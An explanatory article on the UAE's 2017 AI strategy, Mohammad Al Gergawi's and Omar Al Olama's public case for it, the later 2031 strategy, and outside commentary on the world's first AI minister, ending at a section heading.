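# Mohammad Al Gergawi and the UAE's 2017 Artificial Intelligence Strategy

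## What the UAE announced in October 2017

On 16 October 2017, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Prime Minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and ruler of Dubai, announced the UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (the "2017 strategy"), a plan to make artificial intelligence (AI) the basis of the federal government's services. Three days later he appointed Omar Al Olama, a 27-year-old official, to the new post of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence ("AI minister"). Mohammad Al Gergawi, then Minister of Cabinet Affairs and the Future, made neither announcement, but he was responsible for federal strategy, and Al Olama had come up through his ministry. The two men later presented the strategy and the appointment to international audiences as proof that the country was ready to govern with AI.

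### Al Gergawi's place in the government

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler. Its executive is the federal Cabinet, which the Prime Minister chairs. The President, who in 2017 was Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan, approves the Cabinet's membership. For the October 2017 reshuffle, Sheikh Mohammed also consulted the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, according to Salama, in *Mohammad Bin Rashid reveals reshuffled UAE Cabinet*. Ministers are appointed, not elected, so a programme the Prime Minister announces does not have to wait for a vote in parliament.

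Al Gergawi has been Minister of Cabinet Affairs since 2006. He oversees how the federal government develops and carries out its strategy, and he is responsible for its performance across all sectors, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Mohammad bin Abdullah Al Gergawi*. Between February 2016 and July 2020 he was also responsible for "future foresight", the government's preparation for long-range change, which is why his title included "and the Future". He chairs the World Governments Summit, a yearly conference in Dubai that was still called the World Government Summit in 2017. He also co-chairs the Global Future Councils, expert groups that the World Economic Forum launched with the UAE government. He works for Sheikh Mohammed in Dubai's government as well as the federal one, as head of his Executive Office.

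### The text of the 2017 strategy

The strategy's public text is short. In English it consists mainly of the launch statement, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and a summary on the UAE government's website, *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. Ahmad Majed, an economic analyst in a government research department, wrote a longer account in Arabic in early 2018, *الذكاء الاصطناعي بدولة الإمارات العربية المتحدة* ("Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates").

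All three describe the 2017 strategy as part of UAE Centennial 2071, a March 2017 plan to make the UAE the best country in the world by the federation's hundredth anniversary. Its many goals include reducing dependence on oil revenue and teaching engineering and "Emirati values". Majed calls the AI strategy the plan's first very large project.

Sheikh Mohammed presented AI as the next stage in a sequence, which the Khaleej Times' *The UAE seeks to be a major hub for developing AI techniques* (2017) printed as a timeline. Electronic government came in 2000, followed in 2013 by "smart government", which brought services to people wherever they were, at any hour. By 2015 the government considered the conversion of its services complete, and in 2017 came AI, which Sheikh Mohammed called "the new wave after the Smart Government". The government argued that it was ready for AI because it had spent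 two decades building the technical infrastructure. That is a fair point, but the last step differs in kind from the earlier ones. An online form gives a citizen a new way to request a decision from an official, whereas an AI system may help make the decision.

The launch statement lists eight sectors: transport, health care, space exploration, "smart consumption", water, technology, education and agriculture. The website lists nine, replacing smart consumption and agriculture with renewable energy, environment and traffic. Translation probably explains most of the mismatch, since Majed's Arabic list puts smart consumption under renewable energy and planting under environment. The website gives each sector a short purpose, such as fewer accidents in transport or fewer costly mistakes in space experiments, but no figures.

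The strategy also has five themes. Al Bawaba's *After Flying Cars and Robocops* (2017) carried them the day after the launch in a fuller wording than the website's, and Majed supplies further detail on several:

1. **Organisation.** The government forms a national AI council, and the innovation chiefs of government bodies form working teams.
2. **Activation.** Officials hold workshops and field visits to government bodies. Majed adds an annual world summit on AI.
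3. **Skills.** Senior leaders and technology staff receive training, and some of the students on scholarships abroad study AI.
4. **Application.** The government provides all services through AI, integrates AI fully into medical and security services, and relies on it more for routine jobs.
5. **Leadership.** The government appoints a consultative council and issues a law on the safe use of AI.

The fourth theme is by far the most ambitious, but its wording varies. In English, the promise covers "all services". Majed's list of the themes includes only a proportion of front-line public services and a set percentage of AI in medical services, and gives neither figure. Elsewhere in the same report, he repeats the promise to cover all services. A ministry deciding in 2018 what it had to deliver could have read the commitment either way.

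The launch statement gives just as little detail about the promised law. It describes a legal framework for safe standards in "the human and machine working relationship", which sounds closer to workplace safety than to rules for automated decisions about citizens. It does not specify whom the law would bind, what it would forbid or when it would come.

Neither English version has a budget, a timetable or any measure by which an outsider could judge success. UN ESCWA's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an entry in the UN commission for Western Asia's register of national plans, leaves the plan's period blank. Majed's report, however, lists among the strategy's aims 100% reliance on AI in services and data analysis by 2031, with every government body obliged to adopt it. So the strategy did have one target and one date, at least in Arabic. It is unclear what would count as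 reaching that target, because an office that uses AI to answer its telephone and one that uses it to decide benefit claims could both report that they rely on it.

Majed is also franker about labour than the launch statement, which describes AI as supporting employees and freeing them for creative work. He expected AI to reduce the number of foreign workers as well, which would correct an imbalance in the population and slow the flow of remittances out of the country. This was his view as an analyst, and Sheikh Mohammed's quoted remarks at the launch contain nothing like it.

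### The 50% saving

The launch statement's only financial figure is the "50% potential savings" it claims governments can achieve by using AI to reduce paperwork and simplify transactions. The claim appears outside the quotation marks, so it is the government's text rather than Sheikh Mohammed's words. The statement gives no source for the figure and does not specify what the 50% is a share of.

Arabic versions of the savings claim are bolder. *5 خطوات تعزز ريادة الإمارات* ("Five steps that strengthen the UAE's lead") reported the view of Ramez Dandan, a technology executive at Microsoft Gulf, that a government could use AI to save half the yearly cost of its work (Abdel Moneim, Abdel Hamid and colleagues, 2017). The article appeared in a supplement of the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan on 6 November. Majed wrote of a 50% annual cut in government spending and attributed the figure to "some global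 studies", which he did not name.

These sums are very different, because a government pays for hospitals, schools and an army as well as for handling transactions. A department might conceivably halve the cost of issuing a licence, but faster licensing will not halve a national budget. A company selling AI was also not a neutral source for the wider reading. Without a study to check, only the narrow reading is plausible, and even that is a hope about governments in general, not a calculation for the UAE.

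Majed also put the strategy's expected return at about 22 billion dirhams (some $6 billion) a year across many sectors. But the largest item in his breakdown, 18 billion dirhams, comes from a more efficient transport sector in Dubai by 2030, and nearly all the rest concerns travel time, accidents, parking and emissions.

### A minister for AI

Sheikh Mohammed announced the new Cabinet on Twitter on Thursday 19 October. It had 31 members, and Al Gergawi kept his post. Besides the AI minister, it included new ministers of state for advanced sciences and for food security, while the Minister of State for Higher Education took on "advanced skills". Explaining that last role, Sheikh Mohammed predicted that technology would make half of existing jobs redundant within ten years, a much bleaker forecast than any in the strategy he had launched that Monday. His goal for AI was to make the UAE "the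 world's most prepared country" for it.

Al Olama had been deputy director of the Future Department for just over a year and had sat on the summit's executive committee since 2014, TahawulTech reported at the time. The department was part of Al Gergawi's ministry, and Al Olama had helped develop the Centennial plan there, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. He was also managing director of the summit that Al Gergawi chaired, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. His degree was in business administration, from the American University in Dubai. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Prime Minister Announces Cabinet Reshuffle* reports that Sheikh Mohammed credited him with leading both the latest summit and the AI strategy. If Al Olama did lead the strategy, it was very likely developed in Al Gergawi's ministry,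 although no published account shows how much of it either man wrote.

The AI minister's rank of minister of state gave him a seat in the Cabinet, as it did 13 others on Salama's list of 31, but not necessarily a department, since three of the 14 had no stated portfolio. Newspapers referred to a "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence", including in a report republished by GESS Saudi Arabia as *UAE prepares to harness AI as it sets out road map*. In that report, Al Olama described work that depended heavily on others, such as persuading the education ministries to add AI to the school curriculum. He also said his role was to "implement these laws and amend them when needed". The reports of his appointment mention no budget and no authority over other ministries. The government's later strategy document describes an "AI Office" that would broker partnerships and help other ministries use the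 technology. On this evidence, the minister was a coordinator whose influence would have come largely from the backing of Sheikh Mohammed and Al Gergawi.

### The 2031 strategy and the confusion of dates

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, the "2031 strategy", is a separate, later plan that the Cabinet adopted in April 2019. The official notice, Dubai Protocol's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019), is dated 21 April. The strategy's text is the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, which has a foreword by Al Olama.

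The 2017 strategy was chiefly about how the government works. The 2031 strategy is about the whole economy, and AI in government services is only one of its eight objectives. The other seven are:

- a reputation as a destination for AI
- stronger competitive assets in priority sectors
- a good environment for AI companies
- talent and training
- research that serves industry
- data and infrastructure
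- governance and regulation

The priority sectors also changed. Energy, transport and health care stayed on the list, tourism and cybersecurity were added, and space, water and education were removed.

The 2031 strategy also gives a figure of up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth. This assumes that every industry automates as fully as current technology allows, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The strategy also cites an estimate of 353 billion dirhams by 2030 from the consultancy PwC, which used a different method.

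Many later sources date the 2031 strategy to 2017. *UAE National Strategy for AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, lists the eight objectives of 2019 but gives 2017 as the start year. A national contact point supplied the entry, and an OECD analyst later updated it. An article from the state news agency WAM, reprinted by the SAMENA Council, also reports that the government launched a "Strategy 2031" in 2017.

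The mistake is understandable, because the year 2031 seems to have been attached to the plan from early on. TahawulTech was already writing of a "UAE 2031 AI strategy" in the week of Al Olama's appointment, and Majed's report includes a 2031 target. The OECD entry reconciles the dates by describing the strategy as growing out of a "vision" that the government announced in October 2017. That is a reasonable description of the continuity, but anyone who cites the eight objectives or the 335 billion dirhams as part of the October 2017 announcement dates them about eighteen months too early. The UN commission avoids the problem by listing two plans, the second as UN ESCWA's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*.

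### Whose words they were

Of the three men, the launch coverage quotes only Sheikh Mohammed. Other officials added praise, including Hamad Al Mansoori, head of the telecoms regulator, who called data "the new oil of the upcoming era" in a statement WAM (2017) carried on 17 October.

Three weeks earlier, the government had launched a strategy for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label for the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies. That strategy already included AI in education and in running cities. *UAE Launches Strategy for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Shehab, 2017) reported that Al Gergawi, who chaired the council responsible for the strategy, credited the vision to Sheikh Mohammed and told government bodies that they would achieve it only by working together. The first record of him presenting the AI strategy itself is from November 2017, though an Arabic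 daily from the week of 16 October may contain an earlier remark.

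## How Al Gergawi and Al Olama made their case

Al Gergawi presented the UAE's AI plans to an international audience on 11 November 2017, less than four weeks after Sheikh Mohammed launched the 2017 strategy. He was opening the annual meeting of the Global Future Councils, which brought about 700 experts to Dubai. In his address he declared the country an "open global laboratory" that would turn the ideas of the Fourth Industrial Revolution into a shared international agenda, according to the World Economic Forum's *UAE to Become Open Global Laboratory* (2017). He said the government had understood how important that revolution was and had therefore formed a council and appointed an AI minister, according to a Khaleej Times account reprinted in GESS Dubai's *UAE takes lead in digital transformation*.

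Closing the meeting the next day, he told the experts, "We are the world's largest lab for your ideas, for your thoughts." He pointed to the AI minister as evidence that the UAE was ready to act on the councils' proposals, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting of the Global Future Councils Ends with Pledge* (2017). He also announced a Centre for Future Readiness and promised to develop global protocols for AI with the Forum, whose founder, Klaus Schwab, had called for shared "principles and protocols" the day before. The Forum's council on AI and robotics agreed to advise the new AI ministry informally.

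The appointment, then three weeks old, could show that the government was willing to create a post quickly, but not yet that the minister would use the experts' ideas. The protocols were even vaguer, because in the Forum's account Al Gergawi gave no date for them and did not say which states or companies they would bind.

He made a bolder claim about the economy, telling the meeting that AI and machines would double the growth of the world's economies by 2035, according to Arab News' *Robots will double world economic growth within two decades* (2017). That would be a large change, since an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double in size, while one that grows by 6% takes about 12. The newspaper names no study behind the forecast.

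### Companies, governments and the laboratory

Al Gergawi's larger argument was about the weakness of governments. He developed it at the next two World Government Summits, most fully in his opening speech in February 2019.

The argument starts with corporate spending. Companies "spend hugely on research and development", he said, and they were taking the lead in transport and even in space, according to The National. The newspaper adds that "the summit heard", without attributing the figures to him, that private companies in the United States invested more than $340 billion in technology research and the US government only $54 billion. The article does not specify whether the government figure covers all the research it funds or only work in its own laboratories. The latter would understate the government's part, because it also pays universities and companies to do research.

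In February 2018, Al Gergawi predicted that Google and Facebook would soon know more about individuals than governments did, Arab News reported in *Data is 'oil of the future,' Dubai government summit told* (2018). A year later he said that companies already knew what people ate, when they slept, where they travelled and how fast their hearts beat, and that "who owns this information, owns the future". He was right that companies had come to hold a detailed account of daily life that few governments had ever had. But nobody can really measure whether a company or a state knows more about a person, because purchase histories and heart rates are a different kind of record from tax and police files.

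He concluded from these two points that governments "in their old form" could no longer shape the future, as Arab News' *UAE's Minister of Future* (2019) worded it. In its strongest form, the argument is that a government that neither develops nor uses a technology will understand it late, and will then regulate it on terms that companies have already set. On this argument, governments should instead use the technology, work with the companies and write new law. The National reported that he wanted legislation to take back control of driverless cars, 3D printing and the use of personal data.

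That remedy is ambiguous. If whoever owns the data owns the future, a government can respond by limiting what companies collect, which gives citizens more privacy, or by collecting more itself, which gives them less. Al Gergawi's call for legislation on personal data suggests the first response, but in 2023 he repeated the line about ownership in a passage about how data helps governments make policy and provide services, which suggests the second.

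The last step in the argument is that a small state like the UAE can test rules sooner than a large one, and others can learn from the result. Al Gergawi does not say this directly in any of the reported speeches, but he implies it with his image of a laboratory. The idea has some merit. Sheikh Mohammed named an AI minister three days after launching the strategy, which few countries could have done. But that speed owed at least as much to how the UAE makes decisions as to its size. A rule that the Cabinet can adopt without a parliamentary fight may work well in Dubai, yet a country with strong opposition parties may learn little from it about its own prospects. To learn from the UAE's tests, other governments would also need to hear about the ones that failed.

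### The forecasts about jobs and minds

Al Gergawi used forecasts to make his case urgent. In the most alarming, from his speech of 11 February 2018, he said that "74 percent of jobs are expected to disappear in the future" because of AI, according to Saleh and McGinley on the business news site Zawya. Theirs is the only known report of the figure. Arab News covered the same speech without mentioning it. Gulf News' *The World Government Summit 2018 in Dubai comes to an end* (2018) and The National's live blog (2018) also omit it, but both gave his address so little space that the omission is weak evidence that he didn't give the figure. No recording or transcript has surfaced to confirm whether he did.

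The words "are expected" suggest that he was passing on someone else's estimate, but Saleh and McGinley name no study. They also give no country or date for the job losses, so nobody can test the forecast. The 74% figure was much higher than other forecasts from the same stage. In the same opening session, Schwab said that AI could eliminate more than 40% of jobs within 20 years, according to TahawulTech's *Over 40% of jobs could be lost to AI* (2018). The next day the president of the World Bank, Jim Yong Kim, said that automation would eliminate half of all jobs. Al Gergawi may well have said 74%, but the quotation is unconfirmed and the figure has no known source.

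His figure for 2019 is better documented. The National quotes him as saying "Around 45 per cent of jobs will change", and Al Bawaba's *World Government Summit* (2019) has nearly the same words. Neither outlet gives a source for the number. Similar estimates were circulating. TradeArabia's *World Government Summit to host AI forum* (2018), which carries a WAM report, cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that half of today's workplace activities could be automated by 2055. But automating an activity may change a job without eliminating it, as when a computer writes up a nurse's notes. The drop from 74% to 45% therefore does not show that Al Gergawi had grown more optimistic, because the first figure was for jobs that disappear and the second for jobs that change.

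He did offer a reason for optimism in 2019, arguing that humans differed from AI in imagination and so would have a niche in design, music, the arts and content creation. Of his forecasts, this one has held up worst. At the 2023 summit he himself played part of Beethoven's unfinished Tenth Symphony in a version completed by AI, and told the audience that applications such as ChatGPT would let anyone be a writer, an artist "and even a poet". People still make art, but AI now does creative work too.

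Al Gergawi also made his strangest forecast in 2018, when he said that by 2045 people would be able to "upload the contents of the human mind" to a data centre, according to Arab News. Zawya printed the line too, but took it from Arab News. Neither article explains where the year came from or what uploading would involve, which could mean anything from storing a record of someone's memories to running a copy of the person. When Al Gergawi returned to brain science in 2026, his example was Neuralink, an American company that makes brain implants. Some of its 21 trial participants had begun to move devices with brain signals. Reading a person's intention to move something is useful, especially to someone who is paralysed, but it is far from copying a mind. The forecast still has 19 years to run, but nothing he has cited supports it.

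### The speeches of 2023 and 2026

By February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Al Gergawi's tone had hardened. He told that year's summit that adopting AI was "no longer an option", according to the World Government Summit's *Governments must be proactive in adopting technologies* (2023). He said governments would either adopt it early or live alone in a world "similar to the ancient ages". In 2019 he had described the problem as companies spending more and knowing more than governments. He now blamed governments themselves, saying many had "lost the battle of trust to companies because of their delay".

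This argument is weaker than the one from 2019. People lose trust in governments over wars, prices, corruption and much else, and Al Gergawi gave no evidence that slow adoption of technology was the main cause. Even if governments' use of AI is "inevitable", they still have to choose which tasks to give it.

He had also forecast in 2018 that jobs would vanish, but by 2023 he expected tens of millions of jobs to stand vacant because people lacked the skills to fill them. He said people who could not deal with AI would be the new illiterates. He also predicted that superpowers would come into conflict over AI, and that these conflicts would be "technopolitical" rather than geopolitical, the Khaleej Times reported.

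On 3 February 2026, Al Gergawi presented AI as one of four forces changing the nature of humanity, along with advanced medicine, brain science and digital environments. He said AI was "no longer an assistant but a partner of thinking" and might in time become a "decisive intelligence", according to Arab News' *Governments must recognize their ultimate responsibility to serve people says WGS chairman* (2026). This went considerably further than the 2017 launch statement, which had described AI as a support for employees. If AI systems come to make decisions, a citizen who loses a case needs to know who is responsible and where to appeal. Al Gergawi said governments must become human-centred institutions whose "first and last mission, is to serve the human being", as quoted by Dennehy in *Rise of AI is redefining human capabilities, Mohammed Al Gergawi says*, but this statement of purpose leaves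 the question of appeals open.

He also made new forecasts, saying that AI could soon make all medical diagnoses without a physician and that its computing power would grow 800,000 or a million times in ten years, according to Khaleej Times' *'New kind of humanity'* (2026). A millionfold increase in a decade means a fourfold increase every year. He did not specify whether he meant the power behind a single AI system or that of all the world's AI chips together, and the plausibility of the number depends heavily on which he meant. The medical forecast does not account for the possibility that an AI system may be able to diagnose patients long before any health service allows it to do so unsupervised.

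All of these speeches reflect the belief that delay is the greater danger. In 2026, Al Gergawi supported it with history. He argued that people had feared every great advance, with Socrates even warning that writing would weaken memory, yet humanity "evolved when it gained audacity". The examples in reports of the speech are agriculture, writing and law, which all turned out well. Examples of technologies that people adopted quickly and later regretted would support a different conclusion.

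### Musk's warning

Al Gergawi had heard a more cautious view at his own summit eight months before the strategy. On 13 February 2017, he interviewed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, there with Dubai's crown prince present, according to Dubai Protocol's *Al Gergawi interviews Elon Musk about artificial intelligence* (2017). Musk called AI both a risk and a benefit. He was not much worried about narrow systems such as the software in a self-driving car. But he considered AI "much smarter than the smartest human on Earth" to be "a dangerous situation", according to the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk* (2018).

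When asked what governments should do, Musk first advised them to pay close attention to how AI developed. He said researchers could become so engrossed in their work that they missed its consequences, so governments should make sure AI did not endanger the public. He also expected automation to cause mass unemployment and thought a universal basic income would become unavoidable, according to the World Government Summit's *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017).

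No official account links this interview to the appointment of an AI minister in October. The WAM report of February 2018 comes closest, because it mentions Musk's warning and later the appointment, but it does not present one as the cause of the other. Musk's advice also does not fit the 2017 strategy especially well, since he wanted governments to watch AI for signs of danger and the strategy was mainly a plan to use it.

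Al Gergawi spoke about risk. In 2017 he called the future "a global and moral shared responsibility", and his summit speeches dwelt on lost jobs and on companies that know too much. But reports of his speeches hardly mention Musk's central worry, that a very capable system might itself be dangerous, even though Al Gergawi interviewed Musk again in February 2023. According to Gokulan's summary in *AI won't just change jobs*, Al Gergawi's message in 2026 was that the real risk was governments falling behind humanity itself.

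### The Global Governance of AI Roundtables

Worries like Musk's were discussed more in the meetings held under Al Olama. The first Global Governance of AI Roundtable was held on 10 February 2018, the day before that year's summit opened. Almost 100 people from more than 20 countries attended, including scientists, regulators, investors and company executives, according to The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018). The Future Society, a think tank then based at Harvard's Kennedy School, helped to organise the day, so its praise for Al Olama's "visionary leadership" came from a partner. The roundtable aimed to produce policy recommendations and a roadmap that countries around the world would eventually adopt.

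The second roundtable, in February 2019, had 250 experts in 14 groups. Marek Havrda of the AI company GoodAI chaired a subcommittee on gradual economic and social change and described the roundtable's work in *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019). The participants were to gather information about AI and its regulation worldwide, turn it into a governance framework with practical guidelines, and make the roundtable the world's authoritative forum on the subject. Their topics included explainable AI, geopolitics, developing countries and the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking.

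Some of the proposals went well beyond the ministers' speeches. Havrda reported support for a "CERN for AI", a joint international project to build AGI securely, modelled on the European physics laboratory. He also wanted an agreement on how to distribute AGI's benefits. His subcommittee discussed requiring a human to be involved in certain personal services, and taxing companies according to how much of their users' attention they take up. He argued that experts understood the immediate and existential risks fairly well but not those in between, and that governments would need "pre-emptive regulation" to deal with them.

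Daniel Faggella, the head of the market research company Emerj, joined the session on AGI, which Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired. He found that AGI was "still not the primary focus" of policy discussions but was getting some attention, and that policy experts knew more about AI than they had a year or two earlier (Emerj (2019)). He also recalled that the sessions lasted about an hour each, and that the UAE government presented its own planned AI projects afterwards. An hour is hardly enough to draft global rules, but the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable* promised a framework "with international legitimacy". A framework can gain that legitimacy only if governments adopt it, and the participants had no power to make them do so.

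### Al Olama on regulation

Al Olama considers AI neither good nor bad in itself. He said before the first roundtable that everything depends on how people use it, so governments and companies needed to talk to each other. Soon after his appointment, he had also announced that he would develop legislation on how federal bodies use AI. By November 2023, he was mostly warning against too much legislation.

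Al Olama told Al-Monitor (2023) that trying to regulate "everything that has the word AI in it is a non-starter". He said governments should neither ignore the dangers nor let optimism blind them, but he thought fear might be playing too large a part in the debate. That month he also compared overregulation to the Ottoman Empire's refusal of the printing press (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). He argued that fears of lost work, misinformation and social upheaval had kept the press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years, and that people now had the same fears about AI. In his telling, the empire lost its place as a centre of progress because of its caution.

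The printing press comparison concerns a state that shut out a whole technology. It is a good argument against a general ban on AI, which few governments have proposed, but it doesn't help much in judging the rules they are debating. Most proposals to regulate AI cover particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, or would require testing the most powerful systems before release. Al Olama's remark to Al-Monitor suggests that he would accept rules on particular uses, since he objected to regulating everything at once.

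In a keynote speech summarised by the business school IMD, Al Olama said that policymakers need to know how AI works before they write rules for it, and that the UAE had started to train 100 officials for that reason. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he complained that certain players were "approaching this with ignorance", according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. Officials who do not understand a system are likely to ban harmless uses and miss harmful ones. But it is hard to know when they understand enough. AI changes faster than a training course can, so a government that waits for full understanding may never regulate, which would benefit AI companies.

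He also argued in Davos that countries cannot regulate AI individually, because the technology crosses borders. At a UN session on digital cooperation, he stressed that the UN was uniquely placed to lead, according to Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)*. In his foreword to the UAE government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), he again calls for leaders and experts to work together on subjects such as open-source technology and the explainability of AI.

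Both ministers wanted governments to use AI. Al Gergawi promised global protocols for it, and Al Olama argued that no country could regulate it alone. But they emphasized different problems. Al Gergawi spoke chiefly about companies being ahead and governments having to catch up or lose their role. Al Olama spoke more about competence, and about how badly a government can regulate a technology it does not understand. In 2019 Al Gergawi called for new legislation to bring technology back under government control, while by 2023 Al Olama was more concerned that governments would control too much. If Al Olama was right that no country can regulate AI alone, a single national laboratory can test rules but cannot make them work beyond the country's borders.

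## How outside commentators responded

The UAE appears to have been the first country to appoint a minister for AI, but it was not the first to publish a national AI strategy. Supporters often claimed it was first to do both, and some of the praise for the ministers' plans was based on the false claim about the strategy.

### The claims to be first

Friendly and hostile accounts agree that Al Olama's post was new. The UAE Cabinet describes him as the world's first AI minister, as did GovInsider, a news site about public services, the day after his appointment. The New Arab's *Three more ministries added to UAE's mammoth government* (2017) is better evidence because it was hostile. It mocked the size of the government and brought up Abu Dhabi's part in the blockade of Qatar, but accepted that no other country had a ministry devoted solely to AI.

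The launch statement published by the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the 2017 strategy as the first "of its kind" in the region and the world "to promote government performance". The UAE Government website also uses "first of its kind" but omits the words about performance. Neither version appears in Sheikh Mohammed's quoted remarks.

Without the qualifier, the claim that the UAE was first is wrong. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) reports that Canada launched a national AI strategy in March 2017, seven months before the UAE. Its publisher, the research institute CIFAR, runs Canada's strategy and so had an interest in Canada being first. But the Arab Reform Initiative's *AI in the national*, a study of Arab countries' strategies with no evident tie to either government, gives the same order. *Holding Second Joint Symposium on Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Technology*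 (2017), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that a Japanese government council announced a roadmap for AI research and its industrial use on 31 March 2017. Japan's Cabinet Office confirms that the government drew up its AI Technology Strategy that month. China followed with a national plan in July.

The UAE's strategy came after Canada's, and whether Canada's was the first national AI strategy depends on the definition. SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, lists an American federal plan for AI research from October 2016 and a South Korean plan for an "intelligent information society" from that December. Dutton leaves out the United States because he counts only coordinated sets of policies as strategies.

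If "of its kind" means chiefly about how a government works, the UAE can fairly claim the first such national AI strategy, though this is a much smaller distinction than the one on its website. Canada's strategy was mainly about research and talent, and Japan's about research and industry. China's plan comes closer. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation*, it has an item called "Intelligent Government", which provides for an AI platform for government services and decision-making that would help officials assess policies, spot risks and respond to emergencies. Other items cover courts, transport and pollution, but these are a small part of a long plan that also covers research, industry and the armed forces.

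### The case for a minister

Al Olama himself argued for the post by precedent, telling Fortune (2023) that governments created ministers for energy, aviation and telecommunications when those fields became important, and that AI now touches "every facet of life" in the same way. In TIME's profile *Omar Al Olama*, published the same year, he added that a government needs someone with "a holistic view" of AI to coordinate its different bodies.

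The comparison only partly works. An aviation minister oversees an identifiable industry of airlines and airports, whereas AI is part of the work of every other ministry. That is a good reason to have a coordinator, but also to doubt how much one minister can do, since the health ministry will know more about diagnosis than he does. TIME observed that the United States, the European Union and China had not followed the UAE's example, and that responsibility for AI often fell to digital or technology ministers.

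A minister also gives outside experts someone to talk to. The best evidence is the informal offer of advice from the World Economic Forum's council on AI and robotics, although the offer did not commit the new ministry to anything. The Forum was an interested party, because it held the November 2017 meeting with the UAE government and was to be the government's partner in writing AI protocols. More than 100 senior UAE officials also met the Forum's experts in two sessions at that meeting, so the experts could already reach the government without the new minister.

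Futurism, a technology news site, reported on a closed meeting of more than 50 AI experts, apparently the first governance roundtable in February 2018. "You need to have a minister of AI like Dubai does," one panelist said. Some of the others thought this was a slippery slope and asked whether governments would then need a minister of DNA. They wanted solutions that were "more granular and less grandiose", in Futurism's paraphrase. The reporter's own conclusion was that an AI minister would be the obvious person to decide which AI work a government should pay for.

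The report contains one anonymous endorsement and some resistance to it. Al Olama had co-organised the meeting, and Futurism's chief executive moderated a session at that year's summit, according to Zawya's *Artificial Intelligence can be a driver of job growth* (2018). These ties are a reason to discount the site's enthusiasm, but they make the dissent more believable because the experts were objecting at an event the minister had helped organise.

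*Artificial Intelligence Government (Gov. 3.0)* (Halaweh, 2018), a four-page opinion article in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, gave a fuller endorsement. Mohanad Halaweh worked at Al Falah University in Dubai, and the article shows no closer tie to the government. Like Sheikh Mohammed, he saw AI as the next stage of digital government, which he called "Gov. 3.0". He argued that by naming the new post for AI, rather than creating a ministry of information technology as other countries had, the UAE told companies and universities what the government would want from them.

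He expected several benefits from this. Government demand would help both the software and equipment industries, because AI in transport or health care needs robots and other equipment as well as software. Universities would also have to respond. He found only one specialised AI degree among the UAE's accredited universities, of which there were about 76. He also expected citizens to be happier, because they could use services at any hour and would no longer suffer from officials' errors and bias.

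Halaweh's economic argument is reasonable, if optimistic, but his argument about bias is not. He wrote that AI systems "only work as they were designed", then praised their ability to learn from users in the next sentence. A system that learns can pick up prejudices from the people and records it learns from. He also chose at the outset not to discuss the social and ethical harms of AI, saying that others had covered them, so his article cannot show that the benefits outweigh the harms. He repeated the claim that the strategy was the world's first and added that no developed country in North America had a national AI strategy, although Canada had launched one ten months before he submitted the article in January 2018.

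*Artificial intelligence and the role of Government*, an October 2017 opinion article in the Emirati newspaper The National, praised the government's ambition but told the new minister to rely on "high-level experts" to assess AI systems and protect the public. It also asked whether people would come to blame their own actions on AI, a good question for a government that planned to use AI in all its services.

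### Age, titles and a "hypothetical technology"

In TIME's *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), Al Olama recalls a bilateral meeting in 2017 at which a senior official said the new minister was "the age of my son" and would be regulating a "hypothetical technology". The official took this as proof that the UAE government had too much time and money.

Al Olama is the only source for the remark. He names neither the official nor the country, and he published the story six years later, when ChatGPT had made the official look foolish. The story may well be true, but it records only one unidentified person's view, so it is limited evidence of what foreign governments thought in 2017.

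He replied that the official had confused youth with incompetence, and that AI was by now undeniably real. He is right about the technology. The official was wrong about it even in 2017, when, according to Halaweh, banks in the UAE were already using AI to answer customers' calls. But the official had also suggested that the post was a waste of resources, and progress in AI does not settle that, because ChatGPT would have arrived whether or not the UAE had a minister for AI.

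Al Olama had a better answer about his age in an interview with Cynthia Johnson, a marketing executive writing for Entrepreneur, shortly before the February 2018 summit. In *How the UAE's New Minister of AI Views the Future Of Tech*, he said the country's leaders wanted young people to see their own age group in the Cabinet. Johnson was plainly sympathetic, but the policy he described was real. In 2016 the UAE had made Shamma Al Mazrui minister of state for youth at 22, as the World Economic Forum noted approvingly. Al Olama's short experience in senior government posts was a fairer worry than his age.

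Among the reports from October 2017, The New Arab came closest to suggesting that the post of AI minister was mainly branding, by grouping the ministry's "unorthodox" name with those of the ministries for happiness, tolerance and youth. The experts it cited on the UAE's desire for "prestige" were discussing the country's mission to Mars, not the AI minister.

The suspicion is still reasonable. Halaweh, who supported the post, valued its name for the "clear message" it sent, and Al Gergawi was citing the appointment as proof of readiness three weeks after it was made. A post can send a message and also do useful work, and funding is one sign of which matters more. Of the 18 national strategies Dutton counted by November 2018, nine came with funding and specific policies. He placed the UAE's among the other nine, the "guiding documents", which had no funding when governments announced them.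 That group also included China's and Japan's strategies, and he reported that all three countries had started to carry out their plans. So an unfunded announcement was quite normal and did not mean that nothing would follow.

### A shortage of specialists

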